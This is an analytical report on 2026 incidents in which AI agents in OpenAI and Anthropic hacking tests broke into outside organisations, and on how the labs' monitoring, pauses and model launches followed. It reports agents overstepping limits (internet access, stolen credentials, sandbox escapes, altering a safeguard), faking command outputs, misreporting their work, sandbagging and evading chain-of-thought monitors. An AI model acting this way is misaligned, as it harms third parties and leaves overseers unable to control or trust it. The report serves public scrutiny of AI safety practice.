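Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

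Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI service, and they got onto the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few refused, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves, so they did not need Hugging Face for the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

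Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

### Who noticed, and when

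Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, and the company disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs how OpenAI found out, based on a talk the company gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

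| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
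| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI links that activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. The company largely agrees. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one of its teams had seen an agent using it in May.

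OpenAI already had programs that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down while it works) and look for signs of misbehaviour. The programs covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

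### What METR and Redwood could examine

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research published theirs. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the message board. Most of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from METR and Redwood's work.

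Their assignment was narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The formal window began on June 26, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, so they did not investigate the signs that OpenAI had missed in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. Those were probably the most important questions for judging whether OpenAI was ready to launch another powerful model.

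OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators said they would flag important removals, and they flagged one, which concerned how the research model was trained and used.

Wijk and colleagues also had more material than three people could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained command results that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes the team found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

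The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

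### From the warning to the launch

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one.

On August 7, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had performed so well in tests over the previous few days that on the night of August 6 the company concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met the requirements could continue.

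On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It gave no start or end date, but the pause had apparently already ended. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. OpenAI also set a rule for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

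OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI says the runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the upcoming release did not depend on the restart.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later under the name GPT-6 Astra.

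### What the Critical level requires

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. On this test, Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that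 nobody had reported. Expert testers also watched it break out of a protected browser and take full control of a protected operating system.

For Astra, OpenAI turned the framework's demand for adequate safeguards, both during development and before release, into two conditions:

- The safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems.
- The model must meet a very high standard of alignment, meaning that it behaves as intended and stays within its authorization. If it doesn't, other safeguards must quickly detect and contain what it does.

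The second condition also applies to internal use, where the July incident happened.

### How OpenAI judged the conditions met

OpenAI's evidence consisted mostly of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses hacking requests written to defeat its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks forbidden systems in a honeypot based on the July test, with safeguards off | 56% | 0% |
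| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Shows awareness in its reasoning that it is being tested, same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

For the first condition, OpenAI relied on the higher refusal rate, misuse classifiers, and stricter limits for users it considers risky. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the hostile requests, though the other safeguards might have stopped some of those. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. It declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1, while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described new rounds of automated attacks as complete.

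The most striking result for the second condition is from the honeypot test, which copied the situation that had led to the break-in. Sol often attacked forbidden systems in this test, and Astra never did. But a company that has just had an incident will naturally train its next model to avoid that kind of behaviour, so passing a similar test doesn't show how the model will behave in other situations. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

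The simulated coding tasks are broader. OpenAI took real sessions of its own staff using Codex and had each model produce the next step. When a judge model tried to tell Astra's simulated sessions from the real ones, it mistook the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Astra's 34 serious flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. In one case, Astra found a secret key while looking into duplicate notifications and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, which is why OpenAI also wanted monitoring.

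Outside testers had little time. Apollo Research examined a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, a large improvement on Sol's 36 of 100. But it also mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations.

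Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview names the person or committee that approved the release. Presumably OpenAI's leaders decided after a review by the Safety Advisory Group, as the framework sets out. But OpenAI published only its conclusion that it "believes" the safeguards are sufficient. It had been more specific about the incident in July, when it promised to review its findings with both the advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

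### One model with two levels of access

The standard version of Astra refuses much advanced security work. OpenAI first gave fuller access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking results show its performance with Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results.

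Anthropic had divided Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a similar way in June. Both arrangements depend on the safeguards holding for a very large number of users.

OpenAI also restricted the standard version by extending its internal monitoring to every customer task in which Astra uses tools. If the monitor flags possible unauthorized behaviour, ChatGPT and Codex users may have to review the action before the model continues. For software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted those interruptions, and the significant computing power that monitoring requires, in return for more protection.

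### A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

This monitoring works best when a model's chain of thought reveals what it is doing. The safety overview says Astra's reveals less than Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called this one of the model's most controversial characteristics.

The system card gives figures for the decline, which the overview omits. In one test, OpenAI gave models ordinary questions along with an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as writing it in alternating upper- and lower-case letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this much control over its reasoning may also be able to hide things in it.

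In another test, OpenAI told the models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This matters for the launch because OpenAI was using test results to judge how dangerous Astra was.

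Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which limits what the model could do unnoticed. Monitors that also see a model's actions did much better, and one with the full record caught every successful attack when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot. Much of the decline also came from Astra writing less.

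Still, one result did not depend on an instruction to hide. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks it would otherwise have caught.

OpenAI released the model anyway because its alignment tests showed that Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol. This argument is somewhat circular, because monitoring is meant to catch problems if the alignment tests are wrong, and those tests had become harder to trust as Astra recognised them more often. However, when OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which supports the company's case. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said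 where the limit is.

### Did the 27 days change the launch?

OpenAI released Astra, and nothing it has published suggests that it considered cancelling the model or had decided which test result would make it do so. Testing did affect how OpenAI released the model. The Critical finding led to tighter limits on hacking, and OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' tasks on a system it had built for internal use. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the company had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February. But customers could see the new restrictions, so these are the easiest part of OpenAI's account to check.

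The effect on the release date is much less certain. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, and it says that meeting the new security standards was very costly and delayed its research. If the paused training was necessary for the launch, the pause probably delayed the launch too.

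A sceptic could reply that OpenAI kept to a date it already had in mind and fitted the safety work around it. The rollout came two days after the formal Critical finding. Apollo had only three days, and the British institute had not finished testing how well monitors could catch Astra. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was still under way, and it launched despite the decline in monitoring. A fixed date would have produced much the same record, but the record doesn't prove that the date was fixed. Some of the safety work began in July, and a company may reasonably launch before every outside tester has finished.

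OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the July break-in, and the public could use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout. If OpenAI is right, the incident showed that it needed to protect its internal tests better, and gave it less reason to postpone a launch. The training pauses did address the problem with internal tests, but no outsider has confirmed when they began or how much work they stopped, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response.

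As with Mythos Preview, outsiders had no planned launch date to measure the delay against. Even on September 1, OpenAI told Axios that the widely available version was coming soon but declined to say when.

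## GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch cancelled after internal tests

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

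OpenAI's own testers found the faults, and the company cancelled the launch before any customer had used the model. This is how pre-release testing is supposed to work. It is also the clearest counterexample so far to the complaint that test results never stop a launch.

### What the tests found

Most of what is known comes from The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. Mint, relaying the Journal's report, wrote that the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe, and that it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Rai adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

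It is unclear how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved. Mint wrote that the model "occasionally" went ahead without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that it "often" ignored instructions. A fault in one task out of ten would be alarming, but one in ten thousand might be no worse than what OpenAI had already accepted in GPT-6 Astra.

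OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores, the number of runs or the result it would have accepted. The best available guide to the tests is the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It describes one group of tests on obeying restrictions, such as whether a model respects warnings and accepts an automated reviewer's decisions, and another on deception, including whether a model admits that its search tool is broken. These match the faults Jain described, so GPT-6.1 Astra probably did badly on similar tests.

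Customers have better information about models that passed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating computers, in October, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers both groups of tests. It has published no such document for GPT-6.1 Astra. Because system cards accompany releases, outsiders can see passing results but not failing ones, which would be more useful for judging whether a company's standard means anything.

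### Persistence and permission

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to give up when a task became hard. Jain called giving up this way "model laziness" and said that reducing it involved a trade-off, because OpenAI also had to keep a more persistent model from doing things nobody had authorized.

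Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database, but the agent's account lacks the necessary access. A model that gives up easily stops and reports failure, while a persistent one looks for another way in and may find a colleague's password in an old file. Solving hard problems takes the same willingness to try something else after the first attempt fails. The agent has to recognise which obstacles it should work around and which ones somebody put there on purpose.

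The model could also stop and ask a question. But OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do long tasks with little human help, and a model that asks at every obstacle loses much of that advantage. RL training may make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for finishing gets no more reward for asking a question than for giving up, unless the developer rewards questions too.

Overstepping is more dangerous when the model reports its actions inaccurately. A user who reads "I used another account to finish the update" can change the password and complain. If the model leaves this out of its report, the user has no reason to check.

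Still, persistence and restraint don't always conflict. OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. The trade-off Jain described may therefore reflect what OpenAI could achieve with this model by October, and more training might have improved both persistence and restraint.

### Delay or cancellation?

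The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, but Beaumont's Associated Press article, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported a delay. Jain's statement that the model had missed the bar fits either account, because a model that falls short can be fixed.

OpenAI's later releases show that the Journal was right about this model. The company never launched GPT-6.1 Astra. Its next Astra model was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, and OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra as the previous version. Customers who just wanted a better Astra still faced a delay, which was between two and a half and seven weeks if OpenAI had planned the launch for October.

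Outsiders have no such range for Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, because they did not know even the planned month of either launch. But OpenAI had not announced the October launch, and without the Journal's report it might have cancelled the model without anyone outside the company noticing.

### The September 20 incident and the training pause

When OpenAI cancelled the launch, it had also paused training on its most capable models because of a separate incident. On September 20, an agent built on an internal research model reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It did so by getting around a restriction in the DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the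 model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

The alert came much faster than in July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on Hugging Face six days after it had ended. But if this was one of OpenAI's most serious alerts, staff took far longer to respond than the company's rule allows. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that such an alert was false.

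OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and disclosed the pause by September 25. Hindustan Times reports that in other incidents, OpenAI's test agents had browsed the websites of US federal agencies without authorization and tried to gain access to one of them. Australia's prime minister had also criticized the company for being slow to report that an agent had got into a public health portal in June.

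Beaumont quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI did not specify the safeguards, and the company itself would decide whether it was confident enough.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company barred the training systems from the internet and had teams of agents try to escape from them.

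The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses and mistakes in how the company had configured its own services. These weaknesses also let them move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, which matters because the agents in July had been very patient.

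One of the flaws, in the common data-compression tool Brotli, affected many other companies and could have let attackers run their own code on vulnerable systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They have since done so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports this and a warning from METR and Redwood Research. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the two groups had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

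OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed. By then it had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. In mid-October, the only public information about whether OpenAI was still holding back was the September statement, which was out of date.

The pause and the cancellation may have been connected. OpenAI said it had stopped evaluations of its most capable models as well as training. If that included GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could not have corrected or retested the model before October 1. An October launch would then have been hard even if Jain's team had expected to fix the faults quickly.

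### A cheaper model the next day

On September 29, one day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that the model nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also said Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on one test of complex software engineering. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* lists Sol's standard prices as $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million it produces, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

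OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Sol was more open about its limitations and better at respecting what users had told it not to do. In difficult tests, it failed less often than GPT-6 Sol at obeying explicit restrictions, avoiding unauthorized outcomes and admitting that a search tool was broken. These are close to the qualities that GPT-6.1 Astra lacked. If OpenAI's results are right, the company improved them in a less powerful model but not in its best one.

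The launch was one of several that autumn, as the dates of the pause and OpenAI's own list of releases show.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| September 20 | Began its pause after the internet incident |
| September 22 | Launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 28 | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 29 | Launched GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October 1 | Resumed training |
| October 7 | Began rolling GPT-6 out to all ChatGPT users |
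| October 26 | Launched GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 17 | Launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI released three models during its 11-day pause in training. This did not break any promise, because the pause did not cover launches of finished models.

### What the cancellation cost

A company with another good model to sell loses less by waiting. In the formula from the earlier invented example, a substitute lowers *c*, the weekly cost of a delay. OpenAI had two substitutes, since GPT-6 Astra also stayed on the market at full price.

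Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor the old Astra could do everything OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol came close to the old Astra, but Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement on the old one, especially at working without human help. Customers who wanted longer unsupervised work had to wait or go elsewhere. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent preparing the model for launch, unless it could reuse some of that work.

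Sol also brought in less money per token. A customer who moved the same work from Astra to Sol would pay OpenAI 80% less. The effect on profit depends on what each model costs to run and how many new customers the low price attracted, so the lost revenue can't simply be counted as a cost of caution. OpenAI would probably have launched Sol anyway, because it came out on the day of the company's developer conference and a launch like that takes time to prepare.

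The cancellation gave OpenAI's rivals some time to take advantage. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a price cut of a fifth, on November 9, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, it would have been on the market at least nine days before Fable 5.2. OpenAI then priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same as Fable 5.2.

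Announcing the cancellation hurt the company less than it might have. Sam Altman had already ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, so the company had no public share price that could fall. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement, when a reputation for caution could be useful.

Safety was probably the main reason OpenAI cancelled the launch, though a sceptic could suspect that it skipped a version because a better and cheaper one was nearly ready. GPT-6.2 Astra followed only seven weeks later, and OpenAI says it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. But a company that drops a product for commercial reasons doesn't normally tell a newspaper that the product deceived its testers, and this admission invited doubts about OpenAI's other models just before its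 developer conference. Cancelling the launch was a real but moderate setback for the company.

### Did the successor meet the same bar?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it went on sale to most paying users on the first day. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cybersecurity requests at the same time.

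The safety results for the two GPT-6.2 models are less reassuring than one might expect after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. In system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers this fault.

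Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave users inaccurate accounts of its work. The model it now released did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a form of the same problem, according to OpenAI's own tests. The two decisions can be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed much more often or more seriously, and it also had trouble staying within scope, where its successor seems to have held steady. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores next to the new ones. Without those scores, they can infer only one thing about OpenAI's standard for release, which is that a model may do worse than its predecessor on an honesty test and still meet it.

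GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading with each generation, a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is probably worse. On that view, performing "about as well as GPT-6 Astra" was a lower standard in November than it would have been in September.

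## Anthropic's delays from July to November 2026

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that its own Claude models had breached three outside organisations during hacking tests. Over the next four months, Anthropic paused some work but kept launching new models. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced a longer list of delays, and some news reports mistook a delay in training for a delay in release.

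### Three breaches and a late search

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was working on a different capture-the-flag task. They should have had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside firm's test environment left them connected. Anthropic says the models ran without the misuse classifiers and monitoring that protect its public versions, though they had received their usual safety training.

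Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, gives details from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. An early version of one model, trying to finish a task that had no solution, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private data. Anthropic had already reported three incidents in July and, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, another in September. That total of four matches the number of models in the prospectus, so the filing probably just added details, although the Hindustan Times article calls the incidents in it previously undisclosed.

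Mythos 5 nearly stopped itself. It reasoned that publishing a software package "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress who had questioned Anthropic. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Mistaking the real internet for a test made the model more dangerous, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

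The earliest breach happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. Casar complains in his letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the breaches. The speed of the search supports him, because the evidence was already in the transcripts and Anthropic found it almost immediately once OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

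Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning of misalignment this severe, as the company conceded in a September assessment. It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution. This is a sensible addition, but it has the same limit as the honeypot OpenAI built after its own incident.

### The pauses of July and August

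Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic also planned new rules for outside testers and changes to containment and monitoring. By then it was ready to resume testing, so the halt lasted about five and a half weeks.

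These pauses targeted the kind of work that had gone wrong. Stopping the tests removed the immediate danger, and pausing RL addressed a possible cause, since a model rewarded for finishing a task by any route may learn to look for routes outside the task. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing environments that encourage this behaviour, but that doing so gets harder as models advance.

On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty setup could not explain what it did, and better control of internet connections would not have solved the whole problem.

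### Launches between the pauses

Anthropic launched five models during these months.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and pauses | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic stops all cyber evaluations | |
| July 24 | It identifies the three breaches | Claude Opus 5 |
| July 30 | It discloses the breaches | |
| August 31 | It describes its response and plans to resume testing | |
| September 1 | | Claude Fable 5.1 |
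| September 22 | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 26 | Its prospectus discloses a delay in pretraining | |
| November 9 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 30 | Amodei announces four measures | |

Anthropic released Opus 5 on the day it identified the breaches, six days before the public heard about them. The breaches involved other models, running without safeguards that customers' versions have, so the release wasn't necessarily reckless. But Anthropic had presumably cleared Opus 5 with the same kind of pre-release auditing that it later said had missed the problem.

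The dates don't show whether the incidents delayed or changed any of these launches. Tech Trenches writes that the products "arrived on schedule", but cites no schedule. Amodei says Anthropic pushed back some launches, but doesn't name them in that statement. The later models probably faced harder tests than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic had added its new evaluations by the time it published the September assessment.

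In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This counts as holding back a launch only if Anthropic had once intended to release Model 2, but the model may have been for research from the start.

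### Four measures in one essay

Amodei's November essay covers four measures, each of which stops something different.

| Measure | What it stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of models already on the market | When the misuse classifiers are good enough |
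| Internal limit | Full internal deployment of one model | Limited use and further testing | After more testing and stronger controls |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Safety and security work | 14 days after training |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, giving researchers six more weeks to develop protections. This account combines a release pause of no fixed length with a separate six-week delay, which applies to a model whose pretraining has not started.

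The difference matters because a later start doesn't guarantee a later launch. Anthropic could recover the six weeks by shortening the next model's pretraining, RL training or testing. If it shortened the testing, a delay meant to improve safety could make the model less safe.

Anthropic also took the measures for different reasons. Amodei's statement that no incident or specific concern lay behind the decision refers to the pretraining delay. He said the reason for the release pause was that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

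During the pretraining delay, Anthropic is trying to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that over recent months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. It is now moving more than 100 others. This suggests the delay is not only for publicity, since Anthropic could have postponed training without reassigning staff. The company has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

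The release pause comes closest to holding back a launch, but it is vague. Amodei said it had begun "recently". Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks before the essay, so either the pause began after that launch or it did not cover that model. Amodei also didn't say how good the classifiers must become.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. More accurate classifiers would not have helped with those chats.

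Amodei said Anthropic had restricted internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He described the restriction in the past tense, so it may have ended before outsiders heard of it.

The 14-day wait is an experiment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares such waiting periods to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. They slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one, and give people time to study the new model first. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so even two weeks without the best model could slow some research, though staff can still use the previous one.

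### What the prospectus can prove

Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay in its October 26 prospectus, so it did not invent the delay for the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) also reported the disclosure.

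The legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus makes the claim more credible. But the statement appeared among the risk factors, which filled about 94 pages, and companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over one they left out. The statement could also be true even if Anthropic had moved a date it was already likely to miss. And a disclosure that Anthropic chose to delay doesn't oblige it to keep waiting or specify how secure the weights must be before it starts.

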